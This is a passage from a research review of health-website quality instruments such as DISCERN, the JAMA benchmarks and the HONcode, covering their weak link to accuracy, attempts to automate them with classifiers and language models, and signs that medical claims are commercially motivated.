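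DISCERN at least has a published record. A 1998 review examined 47 other rating schemes whose awards and seals appeared on health websites. Only 14 of the schemes described how their owners had developed them, five gave instructions for use, and none reported agreement between raters or evidence of validity.

Gagliardi and Jadad (2002), in *Examination of instruments used to rate quality of health information*, repeated the first review to see whether things had improved. They searched until September 2001 and found 51 new schemes, which brought the total to 98. Eleven of the new schemes appeared only as badges on other sites, because the organisations behind them no longer had working websites. Another 35 had working websites that didn't reveal the criteria. The reviewers could assess the remaining five, none of which reported any test of reliability or validity. Of the 14 schemes that had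 disclosed enough to be assessed in the first review, six still worked.

The review covered award-like badges, not questionnaires such as DISCERN, so it shows that badges were weak evidence but not that all criteria from this period were untested. The US Department of Health and Human Services still displayed many of these awards on its health information site, although it selected that site's content carefully. Gagliardi and Jadad also doubted whether anyone could properly validate a rating scheme without a gold standard for quality. That objection is strong against a single score for overall quality but weaker against a score for accuracy, since researchers can compare a page with the best available evidence.

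Health Improvement Institute and Consumer WebWatch's *A Report on the Evaluation of Criteria Sets for Assessing Health Web Sites* (2013) covers lists of criteria as well as badges, including the JAMA benchmarks and the HONcode. Its researchers searched in early 2003 and analysed 22 sets containing 466 separate criteria. They found no reported reliability testing for any set. Most sets also lacked operational definitions (instructions precise enough for two people to apply the same way), which the researchers thought made reliable ratings virtually impossible.

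Of the 22 sets of criteria, 17 required a site to say who owned, paid for or created it, and 14 dealt with conflicts of interest, bias or funding. Only seven included a criterion on whether the information was accurate, and three required a site to distinguish advertising from content.

### Checking pages against the evidence

To test validity, researchers need an independent measure of accuracy. They usually take a clinical guideline or another authoritative source, turn its advice into a checklist and count how many items each page gets right. Then they check whether pages that score well on the quality criteria also score well on the checklist.

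Fallis and Frické (2002), in *Indicators of accuracy of consumer health information on the Internet*, tested whether the signs recommended in published guidelines help identify accurate pages. They divided 100 web pages about treating a child's fever at home into more and less accurate ones and recorded which signs each page had. Three signs were more common on the more accurate pages: the HONcode logo, a web address for an organisation (such as one ending in .org) and a copyright notice. Many other signs were unrelated to accuracy. Pages that named an author, or whose author had medical credentials, were no more likely to be accurate. Out-of-date pages and pages with advertising were no more likely to be inaccurate.

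These results weaken the case for using the JAMA benchmarks to judge accuracy. Two of the four, authorship and currency, did not help. The copyright notice did, but it is a minor part of the attribution benchmark and has no obvious connection with medicine. It is probably a by-product of professional publishing.

Fallis and Frické also calculated likelihood ratios, which show how far a sign should change a reader's mind. The ratio is the share of accurate pages with the sign divided by the share of inaccurate pages with it. Suppose 40% of accurate pages and 20% of inaccurate ones had a logo. The ratio would be 2, and a reader who had put the chance that a page was accurate at one in two should raise it to two in three on seeing the logo. A sign with a ratio of 1 is useless. The ratio holds only while the shares stay the same, and providers can change them. Fallis and Frické wanted to tell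 providers as well as readers which signs had worked, but a provider who knows this can quickly add a copyright notice without correcting anything.

Kunst, Groot and colleagues (2002) examined five common health topics in *Accuracy of information on apparently credible websites* and similarly concluded that credible-looking sites are not necessarily more accurate.

The JAMA benchmarks also did badly in a more direct test. Griffiths and Christensen (2000) compared depression websites' accountability scores, which were based on the benchmarks, with three measures of the sites' content. The measure based on a treatment guideline correlated with the other two, which suggests that all three reflected real differences in content, but none of them correlated with the accountability score. Sites owned by organisations and sites with an editorial board had better content.

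DISCERN did much better in Griffiths and Christensen's 2005 study of 24 depression sites. Two professionals who hadn't done the DISCERN ratings scored each site against 20 items from an Oxford University guideline. The sites did poorly, averaging 3.6 out of 20. DISCERN totals from the professional raters correlated with the guideline scores at 0.80, and totals from the consumer raters at 0.62.

A correlation of 0.62 is high for this kind of research, but it still allows many mistakes. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, about three in ten of the sites that consumers' DISCERN scores placed in the upper half would belong in the lower half on evidence. With the professionals' scores, it would be about two in ten. The 0.62 is also for the average of three consumers' scores, and a single reader would probably do somewhat worse. Google's PageRank, which rates a page by the number and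 importance of the pages that link to it, reached 0.59 without anyone reading the sites.

The individual questions in DISCERN varied widely in how strongly they correlated with the guideline score. For the professionals, the question on relevance had the strongest correlation, at 0.88, and the question on dates the weakest, at 0.37. The consumers' scores showed the same order, at 0.68 and 0.18. The question on dates is the easiest to answer consistently because a rater can simply look for dates, whereas relevance takes judgement, including about whether the treatment recommendations are realistic. If developers drop the subjective questions to improve agreement, they may lose the ones that correlate best with the guideline score.

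Griffiths and Christensen also compared the average guideline score of sites with and without certain features:

| Feature | Sites with it | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial board | 6 | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Health professional involved | 9 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Disclaimer | 10 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| Privacy policy | 9 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Run by an organisation | 11 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Promotes products or services | 10 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

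Selling something made no significant difference, but the sample is far too small to show that commercial motives are harmless. Given the reported averages and spreads, sellers could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 points worse to about 4.5 points better. A disclaimer or privacy policy doesn't itself improve advice about antidepressants. Griffiths and Christensen suggest that organisations may be more likely both to write good content and to add these pages, and 24 sites were too few to separate the effects.

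Other evidence on DISCERN is mixed and comes mainly from mental health. In *Quality of internet information on depression for lay people*, DISCERN totals correlated at 0.935 with scores on a checklist of what a depression site should contain. This shows that the two checklists measure much the same things, but not that either measures accuracy. Khazaal (2012), in *HON label and DISCERN as content quality indicators of health-related websites*, credits DISCERN with relatively high specificity, meaning that it seldom gives a good score to a site with poor content. However, Griffiths and Christensen cite a German study by Türp, Gerds and Neugebauer of websites about jaw muscle and joint disorders, which found "no clear relationship" between DISCERN scores and scientific quality.

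The HONcode's record is less encouraging. In a 2002 study of asthma websites by Croft and Peterson, cited by Health Improvement Institute and Consumer WebWatch, only 38% of the sites with the HONcode logo complied with its principles. HON's later manual checks should have improved compliance, but it remained unclear whether the logo indicated accurate content. A ShockMD blog post, *10 Websites With The Best Information on Depression*, summarises a study of 45 sites in which those with the logo had better content. According to *Completeness and Accuracy of Emergency Medical Information on the Web*, earlier findings on the accuracy of certified sites were mixed.

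The largest comparison, *Is 'Health on The Net' Certification a Reliable Indicator of Quality?* (Nădăşan, Gasparik and Măruşteri, 2023), pools 21 studies from 2018 to 2021, with 1,040 Romanian and English web pages. It used the completeness and accuracy scores from those studies to test whether pages certified by Health on the Net (HON) did better. HON had certified 21.6% of the English pages but only 1.1% of the Romanian ones. Among the Romanian pages, certification made no significant difference to completeness (p = 0.201). That result means little by itself, because even if all 1,040 pages had been Romanian, only 11 would have been certified, and a comparison with so few could easily miss a real difference. The low figure also shows a practical limit of certification, which doesn't help with pages whose owners never applied.

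In practice, all these tests measure accuracy by agreement with an authoritative source at the time, which is a weakness when judging unpopular views. A website that argued in 2000 for feeding peanut to infants early would have lost points on any checklist drawn from the official advice. Such checklists are reasonable for judging ordinary information about fever or depression, where most departures from the guideline are plain errors. But a model trained to match them would learn to treat every departure as a mistake, including well-argued ones.

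### How a false page earns a high score

A rater can apply most of these criteria without knowing whether anything on the page is true. For example, an imaginary company page claims that a supplement stops memory loss. The page states its aims and keeps to them. It cites a trial, with a full reference and date, and gives the address of a dementia charity. It explains how the supplement is supposed to work, says that it improves memory but that not everyone responds, and lists mild nausea as a side effect. It also describes what happens without treatment and the effect on daily life, names two alternatives, and suggests talking to a doctor and the family.

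This page could score 5 on 14 of DISCERN's 15 questions. If a suspicious rater gave it a 3 for balance, its total would be 73 out of 75. The professionals in the depression study gave their 24 sites an average of 37.8. The page's total would be the same even if the trial had found no effect on memory, because a rater only has to see that the reference is there.

An accurate page gets the lowest mark on three questions if it lacks references, dates and useful addresses. In 1998, writers of patient leaflets seldom gave sources or dates, so Charnock expected few publications to score well on those questions.

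The measures of accuracy can miss false content too. The guideline score in the depression studies counts only the correct things that a site includes, so a site loses no points for recommending a worthless treatment. The same two researchers had earlier rated 15 Australian depression sites and also counted how many unsupported treatments each one recommended. DISCERN totals had a correlation of 0.92 with the guideline score but only 0.12 with the number of unsupported treatments. No site recommended more than three of the 26 unsupported treatments on the list, so there was little variation to detect, and the same people did all the ratings. Still, the contrast suggests that DISCERN scores reflect how thorough a site is better than whether it makes false claims, which is the more important thing to detect in content from sellers.

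Where form and accuracy go together, it is probably because careful publishers tend to look after both. The link holds only while careless or dishonest publishers neglect form, and a company with a marketing department has good reason to get it right. Valizadeh-Haghi and colleagues used Google, Yahoo and Bing in December 2019 to find 216 websites about four common diseases of old age, and checked them against the eight HONcode principles. Of the commercial sites, 64.9% met all eight, against 43.7% of the sites run by charities and similar organisations and 38.5% of government sites. The researchers counted a site as credible if it met all eight, without checking its medical content. By that standard, commercial sites were the most credible, although they did worse than the others on the principle about advertising.

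### What the instruments were for

DISCERN's designers meant it to judge whether a publication is useful to someone choosing a treatment, not whether it is accurate. Charnock warns throughout the handbook that a high mark for sources doesn't mean the information is accurate, and that a high mark for dates doesn't mean it is current. Accuracy alone doesn't make a publication useful. A leaflet about an operation can be entirely correct but never mention that a drug might work as well, or that waiting is an option. Patients need to know about these alternatives, and DISCERN includes questions about them.

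This is a good answer to the charge that the instrument fails at its task, but it doesn't settle whether the task was the right one. The handbook also says that good information "will be accurate" and rest on the best scientific evidence, so it treats accuracy as part of quality. Leaving accuracy out of the scoring was a sensible compromise in 1998 for a patient who had only the leaflet, but that reason doesn't apply to a language model that can search the medical literature.

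Some researchers still use DISCERN scores as a measure of truth. *Large language models and child mortality*, a study of chatbot answers about the causes of death in young children, uses DISCERN under the heading "Reliability and accuracy" and describes it as a way to find common forms of misinformation. The mistake is understandable, since Charnock says the instrument can reveal common causes of inaccuracy, such as old or one-sided sources. But a text can be free of these causes and still be wrong.

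In *Info without Side Effects (iWISE)*, Griebler, Kien and colleagues present a new checklist for people without medical training, which they describe as validated. "Validated" can mean that raters agreed with each other, that users approved of the checklist, or that its scores agreed with clinical evidence, so readers should check what the developers compared the scores with.

The difference between a high score and accurate content matters more when a chatbot wrote the text. A human author who adds references, alternatives and a note on uncertainty has usually had to look some of them up, and may notice an error while doing so. A language model can produce all of these in seconds for almost any claim. It can also invent a reference, complete with authors, journal and year, and a rater who follows DISCERN's instructions would give that reference full marks without looking it up.

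## Software that scores health pages against the criteria

Applying the criteria by hand is slow. HON's reviewers needed 80 minutes for an average site, and few patients will fill in a 16-item questionnaire before reading a web page. So researchers have been writing software to score pages since at least 2005. The early systems were classifiers, small programs that learn to sort texts into categories. Recent studies mostly give the text to a general language model and ask for a score.

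### How the early classifiers worked

To build a classifier, researchers collect a few hundred pages, and people label whether each page meets each criterion, such as naming its funder. Software then turns each page into numbers called features. The simplest features are word counts, which researchers usually weight so that rare words matter more. If *D* of the *N* pages in a collection contain a word, the word's weight on a page is its count there times log(*N*/*D*). A word on every page, such as "the", gets a weight of zero because log 1 is 0, while "sponsor" might get a high weight.

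Features can also come from a page's links and layout. *Vec4Cred*, a paper on detecting health misinformation, lists one system that used 360 pages and combined word features with PageRank, presentation and signs of commerce.

A learning algorithm then looks for features that separate pages that meet a criterion from pages that don't. Naive Bayes, a common choice, treats every word as a separate clue. If "sponsor" is four times as common on pages that name a funder as on pages that don't, finding it on a new page multiplies the odds that the page names one by four. Finally, the researchers compare the classifier's answers with the human labels on pages they kept out of the training, since it might have memorised the pages it was trained on.

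### Detecting the HONcode principles

HON already had labelled text because its reviewers saved the passages that justified each certification. In *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, Boyer and Dolamic (2015) used these passages to train a separate naive Bayes classifier for each principle, with attribution split into references and dates. Each classifier had between 872 and 2,861 training documents, all in English.

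The two researchers, who worked for HON, compared the software's judgements with a senior reviewer's on 27 websites. They chose some certified sites, some they expected to pass and some they expected to fail. The software searched every page it could reach on each site for text that satisfied each principle. The table gives its precision and its sensitivity, which here means the share of sites the reviewer passed that the software also passed. The last column shows how well three senior reviewers agreed on 36 sites.

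| Principle | Sites the reviewer passed | Precision | Sensitivity | Kappa among reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 21 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Complementarity | 26 | 1.00 | 0.19 | −0.11 |
| Privacy | 24 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Attribution: references | 16 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Attribution: dates | 21 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Justifiability | 6 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Transparency (contact details) | 26 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
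| Financial disclosure | 17 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Advertising policy | 16 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

Advertising policy was among the hardest principles to detect. The software found an advertising policy on only 3 of the 16 sites that had one, and its precision was about the same as picking sites at random, since 59% of the 27 sites had such a policy. It found financial disclosure on 8 of 17 sites, which was about average for the principles. When Boyer and Dolamic weighted the words differently, it still found 3 advertising policies but only 1 financial disclosure. These figures are rough because there were so few sites.

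The scoring was also lenient, because the researchers counted a detection as correct even if the software and the reviewer pointed to different pages of the site. This happened for 7 of the 8 financial disclosures and all 3 advertising policies. When the researchers rechecked cases like these, the software's page was often right too, since a reviewer stops looking after finding one suitable page.

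The reviewers agreed well on both principles, so vague definitions probably don't explain the misses. A likelier reason is that a funding statement may be one sentence on a long page. When Boyer and Dolamic had the software classify single sentences instead of whole pages, sensitivity rose from 0.24 to 0.95 for dates and from 0.63 to 0.92 for privacy, though precision for dates fell to 0.77. They report this retest only for dates and privacy, but classifying single sentences might have helped with funding too.

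The software had also done poorly on dates because it ignored numbers, so it missed a date written as 07/07/2012 with no words around it. In the same researchers' earlier paper, *Feasibility of automated detection of HONcode conformity for health related websites*, dates had been an easy criterion, with a precision of 0.94. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, so that figure didn't measure how many dates the software would miss on a real site.

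The result for justifiability is the most worrying for anyone who wants to catch sales claims, because this principle requires a site to support its claims about a product with balanced evidence. The software passed 12 sites, but the reviewer had passed only 5 of them. The experts agreed only moderately on this principle, and it had the fewest training documents.

### Automating DISCERN

*Toward automated assessment of health Web page quality using the DISCERN instrument* (Allam, Schulz and Krauthammer, 2017) laid the groundwork for a DISCERN classifier. Trained coders rated 272 pages about treatments for breast cancer, arthritis and depression, and the researchers compared ways of combining the ratings into one label per question. A probabilistic consensus model worked best and was robust to random ratings. Such models estimate each coder's reliability along with the likely right answer,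 so they give less weight to a careless coder's ratings.

The researchers also concluded that DISCERN's overall score is a poor way to judge a classifier. Two pages can reach the same total for different reasons, one by citing its sources and the other by listing risks. A classifier can therefore get the totals roughly right while scoring many individual questions incorrectly.

*AutoDiscern* (Kinkead, Allam and Krauthammer, 2020) then built the classifiers, using 269 pages on the same three conditions. Two master's students rated the pages after spending two months learning to use DISCERN, and the researchers treated a score of 3 or more on a question as a pass. They used the six questions in Brief DISCERN, except the one on quality of life, on which the raters agreed too little. The remaining five cover sources, dates, how treatments work, benefits and risks. None covers balance or funding,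 so even a perfect AutoDiscern would be a weak defence against a sales pitch.

Their best design used a small language model, either BERT or its biomedical version BioBERT, to turn each word of a page into numbers. One network then combined the words of each sentence, and another processed the sentences in order. An attention mechanism gave each sentence a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and represented the page as the weighted sum of its sentences, so a single line, such as the date of the last review, could decide the answer to a question.

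Kinkead and colleagues measured performance mainly with F1, which is high only when precision and sensitivity are both high. They averaged the F1 scores for passing and failing pages. The BERT version scored 0.75 across the five questions, compared with 0.70 without the attention mechanism and 0.69 for a conventional classifier.

The BioBERT version matched the human label 81% of the time. The students' figure was 94%, but this is inflated because each student was compared with an average that included their own rating. When the software could abstain on the 20% of pages where it was least confident, its accuracy rose to 86%.

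Accuracy was misleading for some questions. On benefits it was 77%, exactly what a program would get by passing every page. On sources it was 84%, slightly below the 86% a program would get by failing every page. The F1 score was 0.54 on benefits, where the software had learned very little, but 0.80 on sources, where it found many of the references.

The attention weights also show which sentences the software relied on. To score sources, it often used fragments of journal citations, and to score risks, it often used headings containing "side effects". A supplement page with such a heading contains the same cue even if the next sentence claims that there are no side effects.

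### Language models as raters

Researchers can get scores from a language model without hundreds of labelled pages, by describing the criteria in a prompt. The results vary greatly, partly because some models had much less to read than others. Zhu, Hao and Yong (2026), in *Assessing the educational quality of YouTube videos on celiac plexus blocks*, gave ChatGPT-4o links to 17 videos about a nerve block, with details such as their length, but no transcripts. Its agreement with two pain physicians was close to zero, with an intraclass correlation (ICC, a relative of kappa for numerical scores) of 0.11 on the five-item version of DISCERN. The model couldn't watch the videos, so this result is weak evidence about its judgement.

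In *Artificial intelligence vs. human evaluation of anesthesia education videos*, Taskin and Yilmaz Ak (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 Plus transcripts of 40 videos and details such as the channel name. Its scores correlated with those of two anaesthesiologists at 0.90 on DISCERN and 0.77 on the JAMA benchmarks.

A model's scores can correlate well with experts' scores even if it scores everything too high, which matters if people want to use it to screen out bad material. *General-purpose and medically adapted large language models versus oncologist consensus* (Yaslikaya, Ataş İpek and Erdem Palaz, 2026) tested for this directly. Three oncologists and four models scored transcripts of 90 YouTube videos about cancer immunotherapy. They used DISCERN along with a single rating of overall quality and two scales for how easily patients can understand and act on the material. A video counted as adequate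 if it reached the threshold on at least three of these four measures. By majority, the oncologists judged 35 videos adequate and 55 inadequate.

| Model | Mean DISCERN score (oncologists: 51.6) | Average error, in points | Adequate videos passed, of 35 | Inadequate videos passed, of 55 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 50.7 | 4.7 | 33 | 6 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 5.6 | 26 | 7 | 0.62 |
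| MedGemma 27B | 62.5 | 13.6 | 32 | 26 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6 | 16.1 | 32 | 43 | 0.11 |

Gemini passed most of the inadequate videos. A health charity using it to choose material would have received 75 videos, 43 of which the oncologists considered inadequate. MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine, was also lenient, so medical training didn't help here. The models agreed poorly with each other, so a good result for one isn't evidence that another will do well.

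In *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information*, Srinivasan, Baskaran and colleagues (2026) found that an unspecified version of ChatGPT rated diabetes websites more leniently than three human raters did. Across 75 websites, its DISCERN scores averaged 58.5 out of 80, while theirs averaged 42.6. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated (about 0.20). The prompt gave only the website's address and asked for a DISCERN score out of 80, without explaining the criteria.

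The prompt probably caused some of these failures. Yaslikaya and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which detailed scoring guidelines brought models' scores closer to experts', although the models' scores were still higher. Their own prompt included the scoring rules but not the published wording of the questions. They suggest asking the model to score every item, quote the supporting passage, and give the lowest mark when information is missing. They didn't test whether these changes would fix Gemini's failures.

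Language models can also check what a clinical trial reports. *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025) applied CONSORT-Abstract, a checklist for trial summaries, to 139 abstracts that experts had already assessed. The best model, with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), reached nearly 85% accuracy. It did best when it reasoned step by step before answering. Some criteria were harder than others, and the models sometimes made things up.

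### Which questions the models get wrong

The recent DISCERN studies mostly can't show where the models fail. Yaslikaya and colleagues asked for and kept only total scores, Srinivasan and colleagues also asked for a total, and Taskin and Yilmaz Ak asked for one overall score per instrument. A model could therefore match the experts' total and still misjudge balance every time, as Allam and colleagues' objection to the overall score implies. The JAMA correlation of 0.77 doesn't show whether ChatGPT-5 recognised a missing conflict-of-interest statement, because disclosure is only one of the four points.

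Yaslikaya and colleagues report results for each instrument. On the scale that measures whether a patient can act on the advice, Gemini passed every video that the oncologists had failed, and MedGemma passed 90% of them. These videos could leave patients unsure when to call their oncology team.

Most of these researchers also removed the material most relevant to judging interested parties. Yaslikaya and colleagues excluded purely promotional videos, Taskin and Yilmaz Ak excluded eight promotional or commercial ones, and Srinivasan and colleagues left out sponsored search results. Yaslikaya and colleagues also hid the names of speakers and institutions, which made the comparison fairer but removed information a model would need to discount a claim.

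*Agreement between artificial intelligence and expert evaluation* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) did keep a commercial category. It used GPT-4-turbo, already an old model by then, to score 200 asthma videos on the five-item DISCERN. The seven commercial videos on YouTube got a median of 3.0 from the model and 1.5 from two lung specialists. The model's median was also 3.0 for medical, organisational and individual uploaders, whereas the specialists gave medical and organisational videos 2.5 and individuals' videos 1.5. GPT-4-turbo therefore did not reproduce a difference between sources that the specialists' scores showed. Because there were only seven commercial videos and the model had only transcripts, the result justifies a larger test but not much more.

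### When people rate a chatbot's text

Many papers with similar titles instead have people use the criteria to rate text written by a chatbot. These studies provide no evidence about whether a chatbot can judge a web page. Srinivasan and colleagues had both people and ChatGPT rate patient leaflets written by ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The human raters gave the leaflets an average DISCERN score of 43.9, about the same as the websites, but ChatGPT gave them 61.0.

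On the JAMA benchmarks, all four leaflets scored 0 out of 4, while the websites averaged 2.74. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini also scored 0 in *Performance of Large Language Models in Oral Cancer Patient Education*, where Perplexity scored 1. Srinivasan and colleagues reasonably attribute the zeros in their study largely to the benchmarks being a poor fit for chatbot answers, which usually have no named author or publication date. Still, without sources or disclosures, a reader can't tell whether a claim in an answer came from a seller.

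Human raters also disagree in these studies. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of Large Language Models in Lung Cancer Information Delivery*, raters agreed perfectly on the JAMA benchmarks but poorly on the five-item DISCERN (ICC 0.37). *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that GPT-5's answers about knee pain scored lower on DISCERN than those of three other models. However, the highest and lowest medians were less than two points apart, and raters agreed poorly about two of the models, so these scores are not a good basis for choosing a chatbot.

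### Learning from ratings that people dispute

Software that learns from human ratings also learns the raters' mistakes, and a test against the same kind of ratings can't show that it has done better than the raters. Suppose every page is either balanced or not, and each rater judges 85% of pages correctly, with independent errors. Two raters will then agree on 74.5% of the pages (0.85² + 0.15²). A perfect program tested against one of them would score 85%. A program that had learned that rater's mistakes might score 95%, so the test would rank the worse program higher.

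A program can become more accurate than its raters, because their random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples. A consensus model like the one Allam and colleagues recommend helps reduce these mistakes. But a consensus model can't remove a mistake that all the raters share, such as trusting any page that looks professional. To show that a program is more accurate than its raters, researchers need an outside standard, such as a check of the page's claims against trials. Boyer and Dolamic acknowledge this problem in their test, which treated the senior reviewer as always right.

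In the asthma study, the two lung specialists had an ICC of only 0.34 on the five-item DISCERN before they discussed their scores. If their errors were independent, a perfect scorer would correlate with one specialist at about √0.34, or 0.58, and with the average of the two at about 0.71. GPT-4-turbo reached 0.49 against scores the specialists had agreed on through discussion, with a third doctor settling the larger disagreements. Nobody measured how reliable those final scores were, so it is hard to say whether 0.49 is poor or respectable.

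Li and colleagues argue that the specialists' disagreement supports standardised AI scoring. A model with fixed settings will give more consistent scores than two doctors, but it may make the same error each time.

Noisy ratings don't explain every poor result. In the diabetes study, the human raters' scores correlated with each other at 0.88 to 0.92, so ChatGPT's correlation of 0.20 reflects a real difference in how it scored.

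ChatGPT-5.5's average error of 4.7 DISCERN points was smaller than the 6.5 points by which a typical oncologist differed from colleagues. But this comparison favored the model, because Yaslikaya and colleagues compared the average of three runs with the mean of three oncologists, while they compared each oncologist's single rating with the mean of the other two, which is a noisier target. Single runs of the model still had an average error of only 5.2 points. ChatGPT-5.5 therefore seems to be about as good as another oncologist at predicting oncologists' ratings, which doesn't make it a better judge of the videos.

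### What a perfect copy of DISCERN would miss

Even if raters agreed completely, software that copied their scores would still be a weak guide to accuracy, because the criteria are only weakly linked to it. A perfect automated version of DISCERN would give the imaginary page about a memory supplement the same 73 out of 75 as a careful human rater would.

Automation may even weaken the link if software handles the less informative questions best. AutoDiscern did best on the questions about sources and dates, and in Griffiths and Christensen's depression study, the question about dates was least closely related to the guideline score.

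Sellers can also use automatic scoring. A company could run each draft of a page through the software and revise it until it passed, adding references and mentioning side effects without changing the claim that sells the product. This would have been expensive when a person had to spend an hour on each rating.

A language model could do more than apply the criteria, because it may know the research or be able to look it up. Yaslikaya and colleagues told their models to judge only the transcript. That instruction was right for a comparison with DISCERN raters, and it also keeps a model from marking down an unpopular view just because most of its training data disagrees. But if a model looked up the supplement company's trial, found no effect on memory and lowered the page's score, this kind of study would count the correction as an error.

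## Signs that a medical claim is commercially motivated

A page from a seller can do well on every quality criterion, so a model needs other ways to tell who gains from a claim. Some signs are in the text itself, such as testimonials and links to a shop. Others are in declarations, such as funding statements and advertising labels, or in third-party records, such as registers of company payments to doctors. A model can read the text directly, but a declaration may be in small print or on another page, and checking a register requires a separate search for the right person or company.

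### Signs in the text

Sellers often describe benefits but leave out harms, quote satisfied customers, urge the reader to act soon, name a brand, and link to a place to buy it. A model can spot these signs from the page's text and links alone.

Sales language is only a weak sign of a financial interest. Of the posts about medical tests that Nickel and colleagues studied, 68% came from accounts with a visible financial interest, and 83.8% had a promotional tone. The odds of a promotional tone were about six times as high for accounts with a visible interest, but the published odds ratio implies that about 92% of their posts were promotional, compared with 66% of the others. Learning that a post was promotional would therefore raise the chance of a visible interest only from 68% to about 75%. Learning that it left out harms would raise the chance to about 73%. Mentioning harms was more informative,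 since only about 40% of the posts that did so came from accounts with a visible interest.

Tagged accounts seem to be a stronger sign. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing* (Gui, Bertaglia et al., 2025) used 1,143 Instagram posts about all kinds of products by influencers registered in the Netherlands. Of the hidden advertisements, 93.7% tagged another account, compared with 12.7% of ordinary posts, a likelihood ratio of about 7. But experts identified the hidden advertisements by reading the posts and may have used the tags as a clue, so the ratio could partly reflect their method. People also tag brands just because they like them.

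The researchers removed labels such as "#ad" and asked small language models to find the advertisements. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for a conventional classifier that counted words. On 95 posts that the experts found hard to classify, the best score was 0.80. Putting the Dutch advertising code in the prompt did not consistently help, which suggests that the models recognised advertising from their training and made little use of the rules.

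A detector trained on labelled advertisements can learn to treat unlabelled ones as ordinary posts. *Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (2024) describes classifiers trained on disclosed advertisements, with every other post used as a negative example. An estimate cited in the paper puts undisclosed advertisements at 17.7% of all posts, so some of the negative examples were advertisements. The classifiers' errors also differed by country, with the German models missing more sponsored posts and the Dutch and American ones flagging too many ordinary posts.

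The closest thing to a detector of sponsored health content is research on advertorials, advertisements that look like news articles. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) collected 186,124 advertising links from 450 news websites. Its software first looked for the structure of an advertorial, such as a customer comment section or one of 103 standard disclaimer phrases. It then used security and reputation services to judge whether the web domain was suspicious, and flagged a page only if both checks were positive.

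In a manual test on 731 pages, every page the software flagged was an advertorial, but it found only about 60% of the 229 advertorials. The researchers chose this trade-off because they wanted a reliable minimum count. A model that used the software to protect patients would miss about two in five advertorials, and probably a larger share of those from careful companies with respectable domains. Health was the subject of 44.5% of the advertorial domains and 6% of the ordinary advertisements.

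Some of the clearest signs were visible only when the researchers compared pages. One invented author was credited on at least 11 domains, with the same name and photograph. Several weight-loss sites had the same comments from the same users in the same order. A model that reads one page at a time would miss these signs.

### What sources declare

Language models are good at finding funding statements but less good at interpreting them. *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry in research* (DeBono, Amar and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool called InfluenceMapper on 2,046 studies of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. Software extracted the end matter of each paper, and a fine-tuned model listed the organisations named there and their relationships to the study and to each author. When the tool reported that a company had funded a study, it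 was right 98% to 100% of the time. When it reported that a company had given an individual author a research grant, it was right 83% of the time for benzene, 59% for cobalt and 54% for aspartame. These figures are precision, and the researchers did not measure how many relationships the tool missed.

People still had to decide which organisations belonged to industry. They identified 320 industry bodies and 1,442 universities and government bodies, but could not clearly classify another 1,492 names. It is hard to tell from a name such as "Benzene Health Research Consortium" who funds the organisation. In 52 studies, at least one author worked for an industry organisation but declared no relationship with industry.

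The wording of disclosures can also make them hard to interpret. *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Named Entity Recognition* (2024) describes older models that mistook Eli Lilly, a company named after its founder, for a person. A large research team's disclosure can be a single paragraph-long sentence, which makes it hard to match each author to the right company.

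A conflict-of-interest statement doesn't always disclose a conflict. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026) built a tool from openly available models that reliably found these statements in articles from ten major journals. They told the models to count "no competing interests" as a statement, which makes sense for monitoring whether journals follow the rules. But a developer who used the output as a list of conflicts would wrongly include articles that declare none.

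General models can make a similar mistake without being told to. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that models asked to look for conflicts of interest often cited a paper's declaration that it had none. One of them, GPT-5 Nano, also described university funding as a potential concern.

Even a correct declaration may do little to distinguish between trials when nearly everyone has ties. *Under the influence?* (Chapman, 2025) describes an AI-assisted analysis of more than 2,000 cancer trials, 72.6% of which had at least one author with a tie to the company behind the product. A model that only checked for a conflict would flag most of these trials. The type of tie and the author's role are more informative, since an employee who led the analysis had more opportunity to shape the result than a co-author who once gave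 a paid talk. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, therefore asks for all authors' conflicts and any procedures meant to limit their influence.

Advertising labels should be an easy sign to detect, but they are often missing or hard to find. *Across Platforms and Languages* (2024) cites a study of YouTube and Pinterest in which only about 10% of affiliate marketing (posts that earn a commission on sales) carried a disclosure. In the advertorials that Papadogiannakis and colleagues examined, the typical disclaimer came 96% of the way down the page, and 42% of disclaimers had too little contrast with the background to meet accessibility guidelines. Low contrast doesn't affect a model that reads the underlying text, but retrieval systems often pass a model only the passages that best match a question, so a disclaimer at the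 bottom may never reach it.

### Records that other people keep

Outside records can reveal interests that a source leaves out. In the US, companies must report payments to doctors, and the government publishes them in the Open Payments database. A system would look for a record matching an author's name, speciality and city, then check whether the paying company makes the product under discussion.

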